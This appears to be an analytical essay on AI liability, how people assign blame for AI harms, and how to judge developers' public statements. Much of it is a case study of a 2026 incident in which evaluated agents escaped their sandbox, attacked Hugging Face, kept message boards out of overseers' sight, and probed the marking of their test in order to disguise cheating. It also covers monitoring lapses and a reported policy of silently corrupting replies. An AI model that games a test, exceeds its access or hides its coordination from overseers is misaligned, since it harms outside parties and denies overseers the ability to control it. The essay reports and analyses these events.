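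She shows the court her conversation with the chatbot and her hospital records. That should make her claim plausible, so the court orders the company to hand over its test results and earlier complaints from users. If these do not settle the matter, she can argue that proving more is too difficult for her. The company's plea of ignorance supports her argument, because if its own engineers cannot explain the answer, she cannot be expected to. The court may then presume a defect if she shows that one is likely, and a tenfold overdose is strong evidence of that.

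The company may cite an on-screen notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Under the Directive, this notice cannot exclude the company's liability, but it may lower the level of safety that users can expect. The court may also reduce the woman's compensation if she ignored an obvious warning on the medicine bottle.

The company's last resort is the development risk defence, which requires it to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, not just that nobody could have explained it. Suppose the chatbot confuses the units in one out of every 200 questions about liquid medicines. A tester who asked 1,000 such questions would expect to see the mistake five times, and the chance of missing it altogether would be 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. The defect was easy to discover, so the defence fails even if nobody can explain the cause.

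The company would have a better argument if the mistake occurred only once in ten million questions, because it would then need about 30 million test questions for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The Directive does not specify how much testing makes a defect discoverable, so judges will have to decide. They may also consider what could have been discovered after the launch, because the defence refers to knowledge during the period when the product was in the manufacturer's control, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers still controls it. If another user reported the same mistake in May, the company will struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered it by June.

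In 2001 the High Court in London considered the older version of this defence in claims brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood was infected, but for much of the period they had no way to tell which bags. The judge held that the defence protects producers from unknown risks, and that this risk was known even though nobody could find it in a particular bag. EU judges do not have to follow that decision, but if they do, a developer that has publicly said its chatbot sometimes gives false answers will find it hard to claim that false answers were an undiscoverable defect.

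### Warnings as evidence against the speaker

Courts generally restrict second-hand statements as evidence, but they usually let claimants use a company's own statements against it. In a negligence claim, much depends on what the company knew or should have known, so a chief executive's public statement that nobody can predict the company's models gives claimants some evidence of what it knew.

On 12 November 2026 four groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The case has just begun, and no judge has ruled on any of its claims.

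The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups devote most of the opening pages of their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) to warnings by the people they are suing. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They also cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". The groups write that, "unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong".

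The groups also quote an amendment that Anthropic had filed to its share prospectus two days earlier, in which it warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such warnings help protect the company from lawsuits by its investors, but anyone else who sues can use them against it.

A general warning is still poor evidence of a particular fault. Altman made his remark years before ChatGPT, and a judge might treat it as a joke or a prediction. Even Amodei's 25% figure does not identify a defect in any model Anthropic sells. An internal test showing that a model attacks other people's computers would be far more damaging, because it would show that the company knew about a specific harm.

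The lawsuit's argument from ignorance also overlooks that people can prevent some of the harm from a system they do not understand, by testing it, restricting its use or switching it off. The groups call the companies' models "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand" and say that, especially for this reason, the companies cannot protect the public from them. A company that pleads ignorance makes much the same assumption. The groups would do better to rely on evidence that the companies' safeguards have failed, and they do list several incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

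If admissions keep turning up in lawsuits, company lawyers will advise executives to make fewer of them, and the public will lose some useful warnings. The new European rules reduce this problem because the development risk defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a company gains no advantage by keeping quiet about a discoverable defect. Companies have more reason to keep quiet where liability depends on what they themselves knew.

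### Do people blame the machine?

In December 2020, only seven of Stanford Medical Center's more than 1,300 resident physicians were on the list for its first Covid vaccines. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". At least 100 residents protested, some chanting "Algorithm sucks". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) opens with this episode, then tests whether people blame a company less when its AI seems to have a mind.

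In the first of Joo's three studies, 180 people each read about three incidents modelled on real ones, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8% to the AI and 35% to the company. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more of the responsibility and the company less, but other differences between participants could explain this.

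Joo therefore varied how human the AI seemed. In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Half read about an unnamed AI or algorithm, and the rest read about Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. Participants assigned 10.2% of the responsibility to Tony, compared with 5.8% to the unnamed AI, and the company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2% when the AI was Tony.

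Critics would predict that result, but the evidence for it is weak. The fall in the company's share was barely significant (*p* = 0.045, against the usual limit of 0.05), and Joo used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction only. An ordinary two-tailed test would have given about 0.09. The shares also had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for Tony had to reduce someone else's share. In the second study, 163 people rated each party separately on a seven-point scale. An AI with a name, a dog and a favourite film again received more blame than one without (3.03 against 2.36), but the company's rating was also slightly higher (6.04 against 5.63), a difference that could be due to chance.

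Wording alone seems to have little effect on how responsible people hold a company. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told 122 students about a medical chatbot whose advice had killed someone. One version described the chatbot as making an error, and the other described the company's tool as generating a recommendation. In the study's statistical model, students held the company less responsible when the chatbot was described as acting. But the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in that version (72 out of 100, against 69 for the tool), so the finding is weak evidence.

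A jury may want to blame an AI, even though an AI cannot pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set of four that included a fake kidnapping and a deletion of business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

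About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One gave it 65% for deleting the data without asking anyone, and added, "I also wouldn't put separate blame on Z Inc.," the company that had deployed it. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors began with identical verdicts. The table shows how they reassigned the 15% of the fault they had given the AI.

| Verdict | Victim | Company | User | AI |
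|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's second verdict | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror added all of the AI's fault to the company's. The second scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The third moved the AI's share to the victim and the user, and also reduced the company's. Most American states subtract the victim's share of the fault from the damages, so if the victim had lost $100,000, the third juror's change of mind would cost the victim another $15,000. In the few states that bar recovery by any victim who is even slightly at fault, the victim would get nothing under any of these verdicts.

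Nguyen and colleagues counted 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. In 73% of them, some of that blame then moved to the victim or the user, though all of it could have gone to the company. That figure includes jurors who only kept everyone's shares in proportion. The victim or the user took on more than a proportional share in 27% of the verdicts. The study had no comparison group of jurors who were never able to blame the AI, so it cannot show that having this option led jurors to blame the company less.

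The law already has a way to prevent this when the wrongdoer is an employee. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to a worker and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the 60% threshold at which it could be made to pay all the damages. A court that treated an AI like an employee would add the AI's share to the company's.

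People can also blame an individual less when that person relies on AI. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), about 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, medium or large part. The larger AI's part, the less responsible they held the human decision-maker, with ratings falling from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale. This may be fair, since the person had less control over the decision when AI played a large part. The finding also concerns an individual, not the company that built the system.

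No participants in these experiments were told that a developer did not understand its own AI. The closest study was *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), which used a story about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. When 50 people read that a user had only asked the AI to make money, they blamed the AI (78 out of 100) much more than the user (45). The researchers then added the developer to the story and gave it to 159 other people. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the user only asked the AI to make money, and the developer had never run the security tests that could have revealed the danger.

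People blamed the user less once the developer was brought in, particularly if the user had asked only for money, but their view of the AI stayed much the same. They held the developer responsible even when the AI had chosen its own harmful methods. They blamed a developer that had not run the tests about as much as one that had run them and ignored the results.

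## One disclosure, opposite readings: OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Within days, different people had read OpenAI's account of the attack as a confession, a warning, an excuse or an advertisement. They were partly guessing, because OpenAI had disclosed little about what its staff knew or had done. Over the next five months, enough information came out to check many of these guesses.

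### What the two companies announced

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an "autonomous AI agent system" carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model it was. It said it had handled nothing like the attack before, though the industry had been forecasting one. It also listed weaknesses it had fixed, promised that serious alerts would now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, and apologised for the disruption.

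On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It presented the models' capabilities, and how far they would go, as new. It also said that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and that it had deliberately left off safeguards it uses with the public, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It treated both choices as normal for such a test and did not call anything it had done a mistake. OpenAI did not apologise in its statement, though Hugging Face, the victim, did in its own.

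OpenAI said in its headline that the two companies would "partner" to address the incident. Hugging Face had joined OpenAI's "trusted access" programme for security teams, and OpenAI encouraged others to apply.

The next day, The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, objected to this framing in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He summed up the company's message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." That is a fair summary of the headline, but the word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's statement. Klingebiel also said that journalists on deadline tend to repeat a company's framing. Here, as with CBS and the Bengali claim, some went further than the company had.

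*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who asked for "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has left the company, wanted a transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to investigate. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had at first called it "mind-blowing" that the models had done all this on their own. By 25 July he was asking OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

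OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, saying the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened. He was admitting ignorance about OpenAI's own records rather than the inside of a neural network. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it.

### An apology that doubles as an advertisement

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, gave the fullest version of the hype reading in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* on 29 July (Klonick, 2026). She argues that OpenAI described its models as too capable and determined to contain, when it could have said that it had contained them badly. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes. In her account, even the remedy helped sales, since the victim was now using the defensive abilities of the models that had attacked it. She adds that OpenAI was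 about to sell shares to the public. She calls the episode criti-hype, because warnings based on OpenAI's account also advertised its models.

Klonick does not think OpenAI staged the attack, and her main concern is the law. The day after OpenAI's statement, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act. It would make large developers report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick replies that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful. In her view, the attack showed that a company had turned off its safeguards and exposed an outsider to harm, with nobody supervising it and no clear rules on liability. She would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, security standards for those tests, and liability for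 harm to third parties. She warns that a poor choice now could last for years, as the cookie notices on websites have.

Other critics were blunter. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." He thought the real story was that OpenAI had weakened its models' guardrails, run the models in a poorly sealed environment and monitored them too loosely to stop them in time. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that talk of autonomous models let OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look unstoppable.

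The wording gives these critics some support, because a company reporting damage caused by a product it was testing would not normally describe that product's performance as state of the art. But OpenAI also had a good reason to describe what its models could do, since other companies needed to know what attacks they might face next.

Klonick's claim about lawmakers is weaker. Lieu and Moran could hardly have written their bill overnight, so OpenAI's wording probably helped them publicise the bill more than it influenced its contents. Klonick herself says the bill also requires incident reports, the first item on her list of better remedies.

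### Newton's defence of the warning

Casey Newton had rejected the marketing theory two days earlier in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, was answering Bluesky users who had dismissed the attack as a stunt. He called this "ridiculous" because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had broken into a partner's systems, the company had not noticed for days, and law enforcement was involved. He accepted that OpenAI might gain something by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubted that this would outweigh the damage of seeming unable to control them.

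The circumstances mostly support him. Newton notes that the attack seemed to put OpenAI's models at the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules, which would require the company to halt further development until it had specified stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Altman was also in Washington that week to press for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. That would have been an odd time to stage an attack. This doesn't rule out Klonick's charge, since a company can describe a real disaster in words that flatter it.

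Some of Newton's critics said the models were only reproducing stories from their training data, much as Salvaggio had said about the blackmail test. Newton thought this was irrelevant to a company under attack. He accepted that treating models as people can excuse their developers, but argued that developers can be responsible for models they do not fully control.

Klonick and Newton agree that the attack was real, that OpenAI did not stage it and that OpenAI was responsible. They draw different lessons from it, however, with Klonick seeing an ordinary firm that cut corners and Newton seeing evidence that efforts to make models behave are falling behind what the models can do.

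### What OpenAI's staff had seen

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together with the press coverage, they show how much the company had missed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
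| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after an outage, then repair the affected system |
| 8 July | Hacking tests are under way again, and agents rebuild the message board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
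| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |

The entry for 17 July comes from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). It also changes how one might read OpenAI's July statement that its security team discovered the activity "internally". That was true, but the team did so three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

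On 10 August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported that OpenAI's staff failed to notice for weeks what their systems were doing. The fuller account is worse for the company in one respect, because one team had noticed in May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance of what that team had seen. In its summary, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response." In the technical report it published the same day, it wrote "could have triggered", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

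Hutchins's complaint about loose monitoring has therefore held up well. OpenAI used tools to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The version it had at the time might have done less well.

The timeline also supports Klonick's doubts about a kill switch. On 27 June the on-call staff could have stopped the test but decided not to, so a law giving OpenAI that power would have changed nothing. Shutting models down is still part of the solution, and OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

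### What the models had done

Klonick's closing claim that the models escaped because "someone left the door open" has held up less well. OpenAI had tried to keep these models off the internet and had repaired the system in early July, but they got out again within days. Khlaaf's claim that basic engineering "could have perfectly prevented" the attack is also too strong. The hundredfold reduction in harmful behaviour already mentioned comes from tests OpenAI ran after this incident, in which it added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. About 700 agents joined the attack. A hundredfold reduction in that number would leave about seven, and one agent's discovery had been enough to draw in hundreds of others.

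The models' behaviour was also stranger than OpenAI had first suggested. In July, OpenAI said that they attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents could already produce the answers. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. The marking did not include the check the agents were trying to fool, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

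This supports Newton's view that the loss of control was real and serious. It also weakens the idea that the July statement was mainly an advertisement, because "hyperfocused" was a mild word for agents that were planning to deceive their examiner.

But the general kind of misbehaviour should not have surprised anyone at OpenAI. The company illustrated its August summary with the 2016 boat-racing program that Jack Clark had recalled in his speech. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models in its hacking tests tried to cheat, at rates of 8% to 14%.

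OpenAI's own decisions made cheating more likely. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those may be impossible, but OpenAI let some agents work on them for days with far more computing power than its customers can buy. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Axios reports that in some training runs OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. Nobody at OpenAI chose the attack, but people there chose the tasks, the time limits and the rewards, so "unprecedented" reasonably describes the scale of the result but not its causes.

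Because of the incident, OpenAI also paused part of the training of models it meant to release, delayed Astra, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. A company that saw the attack mainly as good publicity would have had little reason to accept these delays. Astra's delay was short, however, and its model card was out by 6 September.

### The terms of the outside investigation

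Greenblatt, who had posted the 13 points, was able to investigate some of them himself. OpenAI invited him and two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the evidence at its offices. They planned to stay two days but spent six there, over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning, and they spoke at some length with nine of its researchers.

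Wijk and colleagues set out the terms of their investigation in their report. OpenAI chose the period it would cover, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and repairs were adequate.

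OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. In return, they could describe the terms and say whether the cuts mattered. They marked some cuts in the text, such as details of how the main model was trained and used, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The investigators took no payment, but relied on free use of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the evidence. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, puts the value of that use at about $400,000 and reports the investigators' warning that this reliance could weaken their findings. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them about the evidence.

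METR had wanted more than this. According to The Decoder, METR's standard for a thorough investigation includes searching the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred. Khlaaf told The New York Times, as quoted by the AI Now Institute, that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

The investigators said the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", and they have a point, since they were able to publish findings that contradicted OpenAI's first account. But the questions they could not ask were largely the ones Klonick and Hutchins had raised about the company. Most of the evidence for those criticisms comes from OpenAI's report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

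### The incident OpenAI left out

In early September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also been leaving each other messages on a German wiki and other websites. The agents were doing harmless web searches, not hacking tests. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI knew about this before the attack on Hugging Face. Part of his evidence is that someone using OpenAI's network visited the wiki just before the activity stopped. He adds that OpenAI kept the matter out of the outside investigation. The visits are circumstantial evidence, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had refused to answer when two congressmen asked whether it knew of any cases similar to the Hugging Face attack.

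On 28 July OpenAI had said that it had found no other activity of the same "severity or scale". That statement could be true even if OpenAI knew about the wiki, since nobody has suggested that the agents there did anything as serious. But it still gave readers the impression that the problem was confined to hacking tests.

This episode fits neither reading well. If stories of uncontrollable agents were good advertising, OpenAI should have been glad to tell this one, but it did so only after outsiders had. Mowshowitz had rejected the marketing theory in July, in rude terms that Klonick quoted. But people who distrusted OpenAI's account were right that it was incomplete, even if they were wrong about the motive, and Newton's column gave them little credit for that.

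On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). The company also said it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Unlike the July statement, this admission described a shortcoming without praising the product, and came with cases that outsiders could examine.

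### Europe asks for more

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission's AI Office was questioning OpenAI, and also Anthropic, whose model had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the use of models is monitored. These subjects are close to those on Klonick's list, so talk of unstoppable machines does not seem to have distracted these officials from OpenAI's conduct.

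Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations of both companies as early as December and could fine them up to 3% of annual sales. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. But Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, and some argue that its research exemption covers tests like these. If they are right, Klonick's complaint that most AI rules do not apply to what companies do inside their own laboratories would also hold in Europe.

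## How an observer can tell what a statement is doing

Officials in Brussels can demand documents from OpenAI, but most people have only the company's statements and public conduct to go on. Economists and judges have long worked on the problem of how much to believe a speaker who knows more than the listener and has something to gain.

### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not itself harm the speaker and the listener cannot verify it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such statements can still be informative. In their example, an employer has one job that suits an able person and another that suits a less able one. If an applicant called Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability,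 she will say she is able, and the employer will learn nothing from her statement.

Most speakers have interests that partly match their listeners'. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker who wants the listener to believe something a little different from the truth can convey only a rough version of what he knows, in effect by reporting which of several ranges the truth falls in. The listener can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

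Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the public thinks every value equally likely. The company would like the public to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. Nobody could trust an exact figure, because the company would always inflate it. But the public could trust two vague messages, "low" for anything under 30 and "high" for anything over it, which it would take to mean about 15 and about 65. A company whose model is at 20 wants people to believe 30, which is nearer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "low". If the company wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the public should ignore anything it said, even "low" or "high".

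So a vague warning does not prove bad faith, since it may be the most a distrustful audience can believe. But the model assumes that listeners know which way the speaker wants to mislead them, and by how much. People listening to AI developers cannot correct for the bias if they disagree about its direction. Salvaggio thinks talk of black boxes makes AI seem too mysterious, while Soares accuses Amodei of playing down the danger.

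Farrell and Rabin think that treating cheap talk as meaningless, as a cynic might treat these statements, wastes information, though they accept that doing so is always consistent with rationality. They recommend starting from what the words usually mean, then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also note that people lie less than the theory predicts. A summary in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, also titled *Cheap Talk*, lists ways for a listener to learn more from a biased expert, such as questioning the expert further or consulting other experts.

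### When a signal costs enough

A listener can also look for something that an insincere speaker would not bother to do. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagines workers who are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, who cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example, but an amount *y* of it costs the more productive workers *y*/2 and the others *y*.

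If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a better worker gets the education because he spends 0.75 to earn 1 more. A worse worker doesn't, because he would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise. The employer can then tell them apart by their education. If the employer required only 0.8 units, both kinds of worker would get them and the employer could not tell them apart.

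A costly signal must therefore be both expensive and less worthwhile for an insincere speaker than for a sincere one. A six-week delay loses a developer sales whether or not it believes its own warnings, but a developer that believes them also benefits from reducing the chance of a disaster it fears. Spending on research that makes models both safer and more useful is a weaker signal, since a company that cared only about usefulness would pay for it too.

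CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of cost that signals about AI can carry. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, pay a sunk cost at the start, pay in instalments, or pay a cost that it may later recover. A company can still break a public commitment, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. The precautionary safeguards on Claude Opus 4 are an instalment cost, because Anthropic must keep paying for the computing power they use. CSET also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so an official could easily mistake a token gesture for a sacrifice, or the reverse.

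Reputation can partly replace signalling costs in making a statement credible. Spence designed his model for job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accurate signals. AI developers publish claims about new models every few months, so outsiders can check earlier claims against what happened. But this only restrains a company that expects to need its reputation later, and a company that thinks it is about to win a decisive race may not expect that.

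### When the truth hurts the speaker

The US *Federal Rules of Evidence* usually limit the use of second-hand statements, but they make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's money or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. New Jersey Courts quote the federal committee's reasoning that people do not make such statements "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true." A separate rule lets claimants quote a company's statements against it, even if they did the company no harm when it made them.

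In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court limited the exception to the particular remarks that damage the speaker. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted transporting it but said it belonged to a man named Williamson. Harris later refused to testify, so the trial judge let an agent repeat the whole confession, and the jury convicted Williamson. The Supreme Court sent the case back. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote, and Harris had invented part of his first story.

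Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three colleagues, would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so he lost little by admitting what they already knew, and he used the admission to shift most of the blame.

A reader should judge a company's statement one sentence at a time. When OpenAI said in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, people had good reason to believe it because the admission damaged the company. But the admission did not make OpenAI's description of how advanced the models were more credible, since that description was not damaging in the same way.

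The rule works less well for companies than for suspects because their interests are harder to identify. A man caught with cocaine wants to stay out of prison. A developer that calls its model dangerous may put off a bank and attract an investor, and outsiders cannot easily tell which matters more to it. The rule also only helps to judge whether the speaker believes the statement, and he may be mistaken. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any.

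### The same reasoning in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Call a developer sincere if it believes its warnings and would give something up because of them. The chance that it is sincere, once it has done something, is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*i*),

where *p* is the chance the observer gave it beforehand, *s* is how often sincere developers do this thing, and *i* is how often insincere ones do it.

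The figures here are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Sincere developers admit ignorance 90% of the time and insincere ones 80%, since the admission requires almost no sacrifice. Hearing it therefore raises the chance of sincerity to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. Sincere developers delay a release for the reason they have given 50% of the time, and insincere ones 10%. A delay on its own raises the chance to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or about 83%. For a sceptic who starts at 10%, the admission raises the chance to about 11% and the delay to about 36%.

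| What the developer does | How often, if sincere | How often, if insincere | Chance of sincerity, starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 90% | 80% | 53% | 11% |
| Delays a release | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Does not delay | 50% | 90% | 36% | 6% |

The admission barely changes either observer's view, and repeating it would hardly help, because a company that has said it once can easily say it again. The third row shows that a company's failure to act is also evidence. A sincere company will often have no reason to delay.

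These figures would soon change. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how developers show good intentions, examines how easily a company could fake a signal and how the signal's meaning might shift once there are rewards for sending it. If investors came to admire delays, more insincere companies would announce them. If 40% of insincere companies did so instead of 10%, a delay would raise the chance that a company is sincere from 50% to only 56%. Anthropic's share price rose after it announced a delay in November 2026, which makes this a real possibility even if investors were responding to something else.

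Nobody knows the true percentages, because there is no list of developers known to be insincere. The calculation is still useful in an argument, because someone who calls an admission a stunt has to say how often a sincere company would have made the same admission, and someone who calls it a brave confession has to say how often an insincere company would have.

### Seven questions, and how to get round them

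The theory suggests questions that an observer can ask without knowing anyone's motives. All of them have weaknesses.

**Does the statement name what is unknown?** Anthropic's statement that its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models gives an observer something specific to look into. "No one fully understands the consequences" is too vague for that. A speaker can get round this question by being precise about something trivial. For example, a company might write at length about not knowing why its chatbot uses a certain word so often, and never mention whether the chatbot can help someone make a weapon.

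One test is whether anyone could show that the statement is false. No amount of good behaviour by AI could disprove a warning that it might one day escape human control, but evidence could disprove a claim that one model is harder to monitor than another. Even a claim that is testable in principle may go unchecked if the company keeps the only means of testing it, or chooses a date so distant that nobody will remember to check.

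**Does it separate the unknown from the undisclosed?** *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with communication in which the speaker can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Suppose every developer has tested how readily its model helps hackers, and can publish its score or keep it secret. The developer with the safest score publishes. The next safest then publishes to avoid being grouped with those below it, and so on until only the worst stays silent and observers can infer that its score is bad. But if some developers never ran the test, the one with the worst score can hide among them by saying that it does not know. A developer could also deliberately avoid running the test.

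Companies can also create confusion about where a fault comes from. In June 2026, Willison (2026) objected to an Anthropic policy under which, as he described it, a model would silently corrupt its replies to some questions about designing chips for AI. An engineer who received a bad answer would not have been able to tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had interfered. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It had at least announced the policy, and withdrew it after researchers protested.

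**Do customers, investors and regulators hear the same thing?** *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a speaker with several listeners. Customers want a product they can rely on and regulators want to hear about its faults, so a developer that exaggerates to please one group risks alarming the other. It can avoid this by using words vague enough for everybody, or by putting the admission deep in a document that customers seldom open. Some differences are innocent. For example, lawyers write securities filings to prevent lawsuits, so the filings will sound different from a podcast.

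**Does the statement coincide with a product launch?** A warning about a model's power is more likely to work as an advertisement when the model is about to go on sale. Two days before OpenAI released Astra, Altman posted that nobody fully understood the consequences of AI. But customers also need warnings most at launch, when developers normally publish system cards. A company could also avoid suspicion on this point by issuing its warning a month earlier.

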